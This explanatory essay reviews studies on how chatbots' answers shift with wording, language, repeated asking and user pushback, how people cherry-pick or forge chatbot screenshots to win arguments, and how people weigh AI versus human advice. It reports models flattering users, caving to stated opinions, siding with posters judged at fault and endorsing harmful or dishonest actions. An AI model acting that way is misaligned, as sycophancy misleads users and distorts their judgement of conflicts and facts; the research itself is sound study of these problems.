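No court or dictionary can settle a political question, so the answer can depend on emphasis. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek, on 24 disputed issues. They first asked about each issue directly, in three paraphrases, and took the majority answer as the model's stance, then tried four other ways of asking.

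One issue was whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread from Tunisia at the end of 2010. Suppose someone in a thread has claimed that they did not and wants a chatbot to support the claim.

The citer first asks a neutrally worded question. When the researchers did this, GPT-5 answered yes, called democratic aspirations "the primary driver", and added that unemployment, corruption and rising prices had intensified people's anger. This answer doesn't help the citer, who closes the chat without sharing it.

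Next the citer tries a leading version of the question. When the researchers put a brief argument against the democratic explanation before the question, GPT-5 reversed its answer. The new answer was that democracy was "a prominent banner, but not the main motivation", and that the real causes were corruption, unemployment, police brutality and daily humiliation. The citer crops the screenshot to start just below the question, leaving a confident "No" and two sentences of reasons, and posts it.

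If that had failed, the citer could have reversed the question and asked whether something other than democracy drove the uprisings. A "yes" would then have been the useful answer. Reversal is a weaker method than supplying an argument, at least in this experiment. Over all 24 issues, GPT-5 changed its stance on three when the researchers supplied an opposing argument and on two when they reversed the question. The nine models together show the same order:

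| Change to the question | Cases in which the model's stance changed |
|---|---|
| Brief argument for the other side | 45 of 216 (21%) |
| Brief arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| Reversed question | 27 of 216 (13%) |
| Translation into a language of the region | 30 of 126 (24%) |

GPT-5's two answers about the Arab Spring differ little on the facts. Both mention corruption, unemployment and democratic slogans or goals, but they differ over which cause came first. Someone who read both would realise that the argument was partly about what counts as a main motive. The cropped picture alone would give the impression that a well-informed machine had rejected the claim outright.

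Paraphrasing the question also changed some answers. In about a fifth of the 216 cases, at least one of the three direct questions got the opposite answer from the majority. When a dispute involved two countries with different languages, the models' stances reversed between the languages in 36.7% of cases. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o mini's answers favored Greece when the question was in Greek and Türkiye when it was in Turkish. Someone who speaks both languages could choose the one that produces the answer they want, then post a translation.

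In 118 of the 216 cases that Alali and colleagues tested, however, none of the four methods changed the model's stance. No method changed any model's stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed, or on whether four Arab states were justified in blockading Qatar. Someone who can't change one chatbot's answer can still try another chatbot. When asked directly, eight of the nine models answered that China was violating human rights in Xinjiang, while DeepSeek, which is made by a Chinese company, answered that it was not.

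The arguments in this test were only about a sentence long, and someone determined to get a particular answer could write a much better one. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which reviews earlier work on chatbots' political answers, lists other influences on them, including the order of the answer options, the user's identity and the model version.

### Stating an opinion or disputing the answer

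Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can also argue with it. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and co-authors found in 2023 that asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers on average, across ten models and seven classification tasks. Those models are long out of date. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 short exchanges. Nine ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results may not hold for those models when they reason at length.

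Their main test used 240 short first-person stories. The model first said whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The user then added one line and asked for the verdict again. The line either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without offering an opinion. Models sometimes change their answer when asked again without any pressure, so the researchers also ran each exchange without the user's line and subtracted the rate at which answers changed. The table gives the extra changes, in percentage points, for five of the models.

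| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none | none |

A model's resistance to being asked "are you sure?" was almost unrelated to its resistance to a user's stated opinion, with a correlation of about zero between the two rankings. Someone seeking a particular answer may fail with the question but succeed by stating an opinion, and a benchmark that tests only one of these can make a model look much steadier than it is.

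In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 trial answers, but called it wrong when the user said they were fairly confident that it was wrong.

That was unusual for a question with such a clear answer. Huang and Zhang had put every story to each model many times beforehand, so they knew which stories got split answers. On those stories, stating an opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often than on stories where every trial answer had agreed. Stating an opinion raised Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 92 points on the ten stories where its trial answers were least consistent, and by 17.5 points where they were unanimous. Rerolling and arguing therefore tend to succeed on the same questions, which may well include many of the ones people argue about.

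In the experiment, a model that had already given an answer was more likely to repeat it than a new chat was to produce it. An honest user who gets the same reply three times in one conversation therefore doesn't have three independent answers; that would take a new chat each time. The opposite happened when the researchers started from an answer the model seldom gave. Once the user pushed back, nine of the ten models they tested this way returned to their usual verdict much more often. So someone who gets a rare answer they want to cite benefits from taking a screenshot and ending the conversation, while an opponent who can continue it has good reason to do so.

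Under pressure, several models became more likely to say "no", whichever way the question was put. The largest shift was 26 points, for Sonnet 4.6. Someone who wants a screenshot of a "no" that supports their side can ask "Was it wrong?" to defend an action or "Was it acceptable?" to criticize it.

None of the 240 stories has an official right answer, so changing a verdict might be reasonable. To find out whether pressure makes answers worse, the researchers gave six models a simple program to follow by hand and asked about the result. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer when the user stated the opposite view, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the calculation. Without pressure, 15% of its replies showed numerical working. Under most of the civil challenges, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and about nine in ten of the replies with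 working were right. GPT-5 mini, whose verdicts on the moral stories had shifted most in response to opinions, hardly changed its answers.

"I challenged it and it changed its mind" can mean that the chatbot corrected an error or that it agreed only because the user pushed back. Its written reasoning is the best guide to which happened, but a screenshot of the final answer usually leaves that out.

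### Whether newer models are steadier

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models resist pressure better. Opus 5 ignored every kind of pressure in the moral test, a large improvement on the 46% figure from 2023. But Sonnet 5 gave way to a stated opinion far more often than the older Sonnet 4.6, though it resisted a mild challenge better. In the political test, GPT-5 changed its stance 12 times under the four methods, compared with 10 times for the older GPT-4o.

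Size and reasoning may matter more than release date. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both changed their political positions less than smaller OpenAI models did. In the legal test, o1, a reasoning model, was steadier than GPT-4o but less steady than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up in which Petersen and co-authors found that GPT-5 with reasoning is relatively robust to changes in wording, although its answers still don't closely match human opinion.

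A model that reverses its answers less often than another is also not necessarily better at resisting suggestions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that a suggestion reverses an answer only if its push is larger than the answer's initial lead over the alternatives, so the model may just have started with larger leads. This matters to an onlooker on close questions, because a model whose leads have grown on easy facts may still reverse just as readily when the case for each side is about equal.

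### Slanted questions from people who mean well

Some people get a convenient answer without trying to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how people look things up. They first asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and then for the words they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the queries leaned in one direction, as "caffeine health risks" does. The lean tended to match the person's existing beliefs, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24.

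In a second study, 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was higher, at 0.34. Only 8% said they had written their query to confirm what they thought, and the pattern remained when the researchers left those people out.

The researchers assigned queries at random to test how a slanted query affects beliefs. In the ChatGPT study, 774 people each read one answer from GPT-3.5. For example, some read its answer to "nuclear energy is good" and others read its answer to "nuclear energy is bad". Their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query, by about d = 0.5 for nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

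The participants were close to the position of an onlooker, since they read an answer to a question they had not chosen. But they got the text from researchers, not from a rival in an argument, so an onlooker may discount a screenshot more. The experiment also compared two opposite slants, and either one would presumably have had a smaller effect compared with a balanced answer.

It also doesn't show how far people mislead themselves with their own queries, most of which are not slanted. A study of 751 people who searched Google about caffeine gives a better idea. Half of them searched in their own words and half used a balanced query. A one-point difference in belief before the search went with a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among those who used their own words, and 0.55 among those who used the balanced query. The slant in people's queries helped preserve their beliefs, but those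 beliefs mostly persisted even when everyone searched for the same thing.

Asking people to search again did not fix this. In a small study of 130 people, final beliefs still followed original ones after a second search. Asking people before they searched how the opposite query might change their minds helped more. It roughly halved the gap between those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned to search for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

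The last study varied the chatbot's instructions. Each of 793 people wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities, and the software passed it to ChatGPT with a hidden instruction to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced one with several perspectives. People who got the balanced version ended up with a more positive view of ageing, by 0.58 points, or roughly d = 0.4. The two groups found their answers equally useful and relevant. This shows that an instruction users never see can change what they conclude, even when it doesn't change how good the answer seems to them. The study doesn't establish which view of ageing was closer to the truth.

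AI search tools sometimes correct a slanted question. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. Bing didn't do this consistently, and in the researchers' test with caffeine, the query people were assigned still affected their beliefs.

### Taking a quarrel to a chatbot

In a personal quarrel, a chatbot gets only one side of the story, from someone who would like to be in the right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster had. The models took the poster's side in 51%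 of these cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In each, some participants got a reply that affirmed their behaviour and others got one that criticised it. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The last two columns of the table give the difference in these ratings between the two groups.

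| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict from the participant's own life, in a live chat of eight rounds | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Judging by the published confidence intervals, they were roughly d = 0.6 for feeling in the right and d = 0.3 for willingness to repair. People already have a view of their own conflicts, so one conversation probably changes it less. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

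None of the experiments had a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. The figures therefore compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and some of the difference may come from people who softened after criticism. The difference between consulting a flattering chatbot and consulting nobody might be smaller.

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the source more, often describing these chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Someone who leaves such a conversation surer of their case and convinced the chatbot was fair has good reason to send the answer to the other party in good faith. But all the participants took the part of the person being advised, so these results don't show how a partner or colleague would react to a screenshot explaining that they were in the wrong.

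### What a screenshot leaves out

Researchers have varied most of what a typical screenshot leaves out, with measurable results.

| Missing from the picture | What happened when researchers varied it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Identical questions got opposite verdicts on 11% to 50% of hard legal cases, depending on the model (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme) |
| Exact prompt | GPT-4 gave both answers on 133 of 138 insurance scenarios across nine wordings (Purushothama and colleagues) |
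| Original language | Stances reversed between two languages in 36.7% of cases (Alali and colleagues) |
| Earlier turns | A user's stated opinion changed up to 38% more moral verdicts, in percentage points (Huang and Zhang) |
| Model version | The same opinion moved Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 2.9 (Huang and Zhang) |
| Settings and hidden instructions | A request for balance shifted readers' beliefs by 0.58 points (Leung and Urminsky) |

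These figures can't be added together, because they come from different models and questions, and the last one measures people's beliefs rather than the chatbot's answers. But someone could combine the methods by complaining about the other side for a while, asking a leading question in a fresh version of the chat, trying it on two models and keeping the best reply. The tests above mostly change one thing at a time, so they probably understate what a persistent person could get.

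How often people do this is unknown. The experiments measure only parts of selective harvesting, and none counts the answers that real citers discarded. To count these, a researcher would need the full chat histories of people who post screenshots, including deleted chats. The citers themselves may not remember, because someone who rewords a question after the first answer seemed to miss the point may never think of it as a second attempt.

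### Forged screenshots

Someone can also make up a chatbot's answer instead of asking for one. Desktop browsers have built-in tools for editing the text of any open page, so a person with no image-editing skills can replace ChatGPT's words with their own and take a screenshot. The fonts and layout will be right, and checking the image for signs of tampering won't expose the fake because they changed the text before taking the screenshot.

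A dictated answer is even harder to catch. The person citing it tells the chatbot to reply to the next message with a particular sentence, asks the question, and then crops out the instruction. Because the chatbot did produce the sentence, even a link to that single response would appear to confirm it. Onlookers need to see the whole conversation to find the instruction.

Repeating the question, as PolitiFact did with Alexa, can easily fail to reproduce an answer the chatbot really gave. If a model gives an answer once in 20 tries, someone who asks five times will miss it 77% of the time. Getting the same answer shows that nobody needed to forge the screenshot, but it doesn't prove that the screenshot is real.

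Whether the citer forged the chatbot's answer or kept asking until it gave the one they wanted may not matter much for the claim under dispute. A forged endorsement is equally easy to produce whether the claim is true or false, so it should not change anyone's mind. In the compiler example, an endorsement from someone willing to ask ten times was worth almost as little as evidence. But a forger who is caught has plainly lied, while someone who asked ten times can still truthfully say that the chatbot gave that answer.

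## Advice experiments: when people give more weight to a machine than to a person

After a citer finds the answer they wanted, it still has to persuade someone. Psychologists began measuring how people respond to advice from machines long before chatbots existed. They mostly used numerical estimates so they could see exactly how much the advice changed each one.

### How a judge–advisor experiment works

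The standard method is the judge–advisor experiment. The "judge" is the participant, and the adviser is whoever or whatever offers a second opinion. It has three steps:

1. The participant estimates something uncertain, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph.
2. The experimenter shows the participant an adviser's estimate and says where it came from.
3. The participant gives a final estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy.

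The result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant is asked what percentage of professional programmers use F#. They guess 10%, the advice is 2%, and they change their answer to 7%. The weight they gave the advice is (7 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10) = 0.375, because they moved three of the eight percentage points between their guess and the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

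The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, and it is negative when someone moves away from the advice. An average can also mislead. If ten people average 0.4, each may have moved two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or four may have adopted it fully while six ignored it.

People usually move their estimates less than halfway towards the advice they receive. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey and co-authors combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 48% towards those who sounded good. This is generally too little, because someone who hears one randomly chosen person's estimate should normally average it with their own, giving it a weight of 0.5, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) explain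 in *Algorithm appreciation*. Giving a machine more weight than a person is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

The idea that people distrust algorithms goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl described experts' disbelief at evidence that statistical formulas predicted better than they did. Similar anecdotes circulated for decades before anyone tested the idea, and the early tests gave conflicting results. People preferred their friends' recommendations of books and films to a computer's, and imagined patients followed a doctor's advice more often than a computer's. But people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human.

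Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave distrust of algorithms its usual name in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had first seen how the algorithm performed, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than the human. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

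Logg and colleagues point out that this work doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, though other researchers have often cited it as proof that they do. Participants became averse to the algorithm because they had watched it fail. Those who had not seen any results either chose the algorithm more often than the human or had no clear preference.

Logg and colleagues then tested how people respond to advice before they have seen an error. Everyone in each experiment got the same advice, and only the description of its source differed. The advice was usually an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm.

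| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight if from an algorithm | Weight if from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the first experiment the advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. On these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would revise the guess to 152 after advice from an algorithm and to 149 after the same advice from people. The effect size was d = 0.42, between small and medium. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers who specialize in decision-making to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give the algorithm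 less weight.

People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. In another experiment, where 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's and 66% chose it over their own.

Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security to make forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017, and gave both groups the same advice. The public gave the advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, while the professionals gave little weight to any advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts ended up less accurate than the public's.

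If arguments work the same way, a chatbot screenshot will persuade onlookers more easily than the opponent, who has already taken a position and may know the subject well. Onlookers often have neither a firm view nor expertise, which makes them more like the members of the public who favoured the algorithm.

But the word "algorithm" may have suggested something different from a chatbot. When Logg and colleagues asked people to define it, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, which was the most common kind of answer. A calculation seems a natural way to estimate a weight. ChatGPT writes prose, and most of its users have seen it make mistakes, so Dietvorst's participants who had watched an algorithm fail may be a better comparison.

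### Which tasks favour the machine

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors tried to explain the conflicting results with a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025). They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at a task, and whether the task calls for personalisation, meaning attention to somebody's particular circumstances. They predict that people will prefer AI only when it seems more capable and the task doesn't seem to need personalisation.

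The data fitted this account. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI (d = 0.27, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = 0.50, 95% CI 0.37 to 0.63). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of work where people favour AI. They resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Lu explains that people see themselves as unique and doubt that a machine can grasp their situation.

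The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* includes a check in which the researchers divided the tasks at the median on each scale. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Less need for personalisation | More need for personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Results vary widely around these averages. For the one favourable combination, the supplement gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.26 to 0.66, the range that should contain the results of four in five new studies. So even for an impersonal task at which AI seems capable, a new study could easily find that people prefer the human.

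On this account, a chatbot's authority should depend on the kind of dispute. Whether the F# compiler will reject a piece of code is an impersonal question, and people may well think a machine is better at answering it. Who behaved worse in a couple's quarrel is a very personal question. "Is F# better than C#?" falls in between, because the answer depends partly on what the programmer wants to build. However, an onlooker might care less about personalisation than the people in these studies did, because the answer concerns someone else's life.

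Several other things affected the results. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI:

- when the AI was a physical robot rather than software
- when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour
- when each participant saw only one of the two sources
- in countries with low unemployment

Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

At least one of these findings is shaky. *AI aversion or appreciation* reports that robots did better than software, but *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 consumers, reports a mild preference against AI overall (d = −0.21) and the most negative responses to robots. The two reviews cover different kinds of response, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a factor whose effect reverses between reviews isn't a safe basis for predictions.

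The work by Qin and colleagues also includes no article from after 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year. The participants were responding to things like robo-advisers, hiring software and medical algorithms. People may now think AI is more capable at many of the same tasks. If the account is right, that should increase appreciation of AI on impersonal questions but not on personal ones.

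### People who must decide and people who only read

Most of these participants had something to decide, while an onlooker can read a thread without deciding anything. In *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking* (*Journal of Public Policy & Marketing*, special issue on generative AI), Manhui Jin, Zhiyong Yang, Traci Freling and Narayanan Janakiraman distinguish decision-makers, who accept or reject a recommendation, from bystanders, who only evaluate what a human or an AI has produced.

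Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders' responses to human and AI content did not differ significantly. The American Marketing Association's practitioner summary, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, illustrates this with health plans. People are more likely to adopt a plan when a human recommends it, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

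Jin and co-authors also found that the preference for humans weakened as a decision felt more remote, or "psychologically distant". A choice that hardly affects you is one example of a distant decision.

This is the closest any of the reviews comes to an onlooker's position. Someone who reads the F# thread out of curiosity is a bystander, and the result suggests that this reader won't rate the argument lower because a chatbot wrote it. A manager who reads the same thread before choosing a language for a two-year project is a decision-maker, even without posting. The opponent is also closer to a decision-maker, because they have to concede or keep arguing. People with the least at stake might therefore be the most receptive to a citer's screenshot.

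That inference needs some caution, because studies that find no significant difference can still miss a small preference in either direction. Ratings of content also don't show whether people believe it, since an onlooker could rate the chatbot's answer as clear and well argued and still think C# is better. And the studies of bystanders may have differed from the studies of decision-makers in ways other than the participant's role, such as the subjects they covered.

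One experiment also fits the idea of distance poorly. For a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts asked 384 people to make investment decisions with advice from a human or an AI. They gave more weight to the human's advice. Neither the size of the stakes nor whether they were deciding for themselves or for somebody else affected the weight they gave the AI's advice. But someone who invests another person's money still has to decide, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people only read.

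### ChatGPT against students and experts

Experiments with language models are fewer and use old models. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised February 2026), Fu and Hanaki ran a judge–advisor experiment at the University of Osaka. Students read 30 news articles in Japanese. Some were written by people, some by GPT-2, an early language model, and some were begun by a person and continued by GPT-2. For each article, the students estimated what percentage a human had written, saw advice, and then estimated again.

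In the main experiment, in late 2023 and late 2024, 45 students got their advice from GPT-4 and 42 got it from another student in their group. They gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.592 and students' advice 0.326. At those averages, someone whose first estimate was 40 points from the advice would move about 24 points towards ChatGPT but 13 towards a fellow student.

The difference in accuracy between ChatGPT and the students was too small to justify this much extra weight. Both missed the true percentage by about 28 points on average, and the difference between them, though statistically detectable, was only about a fifth of a point. Someone who answered 50% every time would have missed by about 40 points, so advice from either source was useful.

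The advice was a number without any reasons, so eloquence can't explain the gap. But ChatGPT and the students gave different estimates, which might explain some of it. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone identical advice.

Fu and Hanaki added more sessions in 2025, with 133 students and a new kind of adviser, university linguists.

| Adviser | Sessions | Weight of advice |
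|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2023–2024 | 0.592 |
| Fellow students | 2023–2024 | 0.326 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.551 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2025 | 0.505 |
| Students from the earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.322 |

Participants still gave much more weight to ChatGPT's advice than to the students', but in the same year they gave more weight to the linguists' advice than to ChatGPT's. The linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate on average than ChatGPT's, though Fu and Hanaki warn against comparing them directly because they did not pay the linguists for accuracy. The participants didn't know that, and seem to have responded to the linguists' title.

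It isn't clear why students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than before. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed over time. But the share of students who expected AI to do better than people at the task did not differ significantly between the two sets of sessions. The researchers had also moved the questionnaire from after the task to before it.

These results suggest that whether citing a chatbot helps an argument depends on the source it replaces. Citing ChatGPT is probably more persuasive than writing "my friend says", but it may be less persuasive than quoting a member of the F# compiler team.

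### Moral advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used a question with no right answer, unlike those in the Osaka experiment. They asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. In May 2023, 1,269 American participants answered after reading a short transcript in which an adviser recommended for or against sacrificing one life to save five.

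The advice came from answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022. Half the participants read that it came from ChatGPT, and the others read that it came from a moral adviser. The researchers deleted the reasons from half the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows the share of each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised in favour | Advised against | Difference |
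|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

These effects are very large, but they come from comparing opposite advice, and no group judged the dilemma without advice. Most people normally say that pushing the stranger is wrong, so the advice in favour of pushing probably caused most of the difference.

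Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they did not follow it measurably more often. Krügel and colleagues conclude that a moral dilemma is a burden and that people will take almost any advice to escape it. They think people then justify to themselves having followed it. Participants who had followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than did those who had followed identically worded advice from the moral adviser, but they rated ChatGPT lower as a moral authority.

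This explanation may not apply to ordinary arguments. Someone who has defended C# for years isn't looking for relief from a hard choice. The transcripts also gave familiar reasons about the value of a life, which participants could have thought of themselves, whereas a screenshot that explains an unfamiliar feature of F# gives its reader new information.

The source made little difference, and Krügel and colleagues found no significant variation among the four versions for advice in either direction. ChatGPT's advice produced a smaller difference than the moral adviser's, especially when it included reasons, so people may give the chatbot's advice slightly less weight, even though these tests didn't detect it. The researchers kept only participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, and onlookers who skim a thread may be less attentive.

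The participants, much like someone looking at a screenshot, read a question that somebody else had asked and ChatGPT's answer. In an earlier study, Krügel and colleagues had asked ChatGPT in several wordings about sacrificing one person to save five, and it sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. For this experiment, they picked two of six transcripts because these contained clear advice and several sentences of argument. A citer who wanted a persuasive screenshot would choose in the same way. The researchers add that ChatGPT has since begun to recognise the dilemma and no longer takes a side, so a citer would now find it harder to get such an answer.

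### Persuasion without trust

An onlooker may dislike chatbots and still be persuaded by one. Aydin and Malle (2024) showed this in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, using two legal dilemmas adapted from real cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. Participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for one side, and rated their support again. The only difference between groups was whether the argument was attributed to a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", with no particular model named.

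In the first study, with 196 people, arguments moved opinion by 5 to 9 points in the intended direction. The shift was about the same whether the adviser was the AI or the human, but people approved of the AI less. In the insanity case, the AI's approval score was 49 and the human's was 59. In the parole case, the scores were 54 and 62, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People's approval of the adviser was unrelated to how far their opinions shifted.

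In the second study, 211 people each read about one case and heard from both advisers, who took opposite sides. This resembles a thread in which one person posts a chatbot's answer and another replies in their own words. The direct contrast widened the approval gap to 23 points in the insanity case, but the AI's arguments still moved people about as much as the human's. Participants thought the AI was almost as competent and reliable as the human, but they trusted it much less to be ethical and sincere.

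Both studies were large enough to detect a difference of about d = 0.4 between the advisers, so they could have missed a slight tendency to give the AI's advice less weight. However, a further statistical test in the second study favoured no difference over a difference in both cases.

These results differ from the pattern in *AI aversion or appreciation*, where AI did better on attitudes than on behaviour. The measures are different, since taking a medicine may have consequences that changing a rating does not. But the results show that a reply such as "I don't trust anything ChatGPT says" is poor evidence that the chatbot's answer had no effect on the person replying.

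### An adviser without a citer

In all these experiments, participants got the advice directly from the adviser or through the researchers, not from someone trying to win an argument. Fu and Hanaki, for example, asked GPT-4 the same question about each article 24 times and showed each student one of the 24 answers at random, as an honest citer would. A dishonest citer would look through all 24 and post the one that best supported their argument, and the student would then give the weight of 0.592 to a much less informative number.

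A few researchers have studied AI advice that passes through a person before it reaches the reader. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compares investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a human banker together. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* that researchers still know little about how much people value such combined advice. But a banker's job is to check the advice and correct it for the customer's benefit, whereas the programmer who posts the F# screenshot has picked it to win an argument.

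A citer could therefore make a chatbot's answer more or less persuasive than it was in these experiments. Onlookers who like the citer may take the post as a sign that a sensible person has read the answer and agrees with it. Others may suspect that the citer kept asking until the chatbot agreed. An experimenter could measure this by showing all participants the same chatbot answer, but telling some that it was the only answer given and others that a rival in the argument had chosen it from five.

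## Label experiments: the same text attributed to a person or to AI

Most of the advice experiments gave people a number or a recommendation. When people cite a chatbot's answer, it usually contains an argument as well, so experiments that change only the source label on a written argument match that situation more closely.

Some of these experiments add a third group that sees no label, so the AI label can be compared with both a human label and no label. The two comparisons can give different results. If an argument for F# moves opinion by 8 points under a programmer's name, by 5 under ChatGPT's and by 5 with no name, it is less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label, but just as persuasive as with no label. The first comparison is useful to someone choosing between quoting ChatGPT and quoting a programmer, and the second to someone deciding whether to admit that the words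 came from ChatGPT.

### Arguments that worked under any label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) used this design with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100, then read a message in favour of it and rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. One group saw a label attributing the message to "an expert AI model", another saw a label attributing it to a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

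Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points more, with an interval from 1.7 less to 2.0 more). The labels also did not measurably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

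About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the labels can't explain the result. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

The experiment could have missed a small penalty. Its results are consistent with an AI label that removed 2 of the 10 points, but not with one that removed most of them. In their 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues reported a penalty of about 3 points compared with the human label among older people. In the abstract of the published version, they describe the overall pattern as robust across ages.

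The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views, because a message has to persuade before a label can weaken it. Someone who has defended C# for years would presumably shift much less than 10 points, whatever the label. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for arguments based on evidence and expert opinion, and they suspect that the author matters less for such arguments than for personal or emotional appeals.

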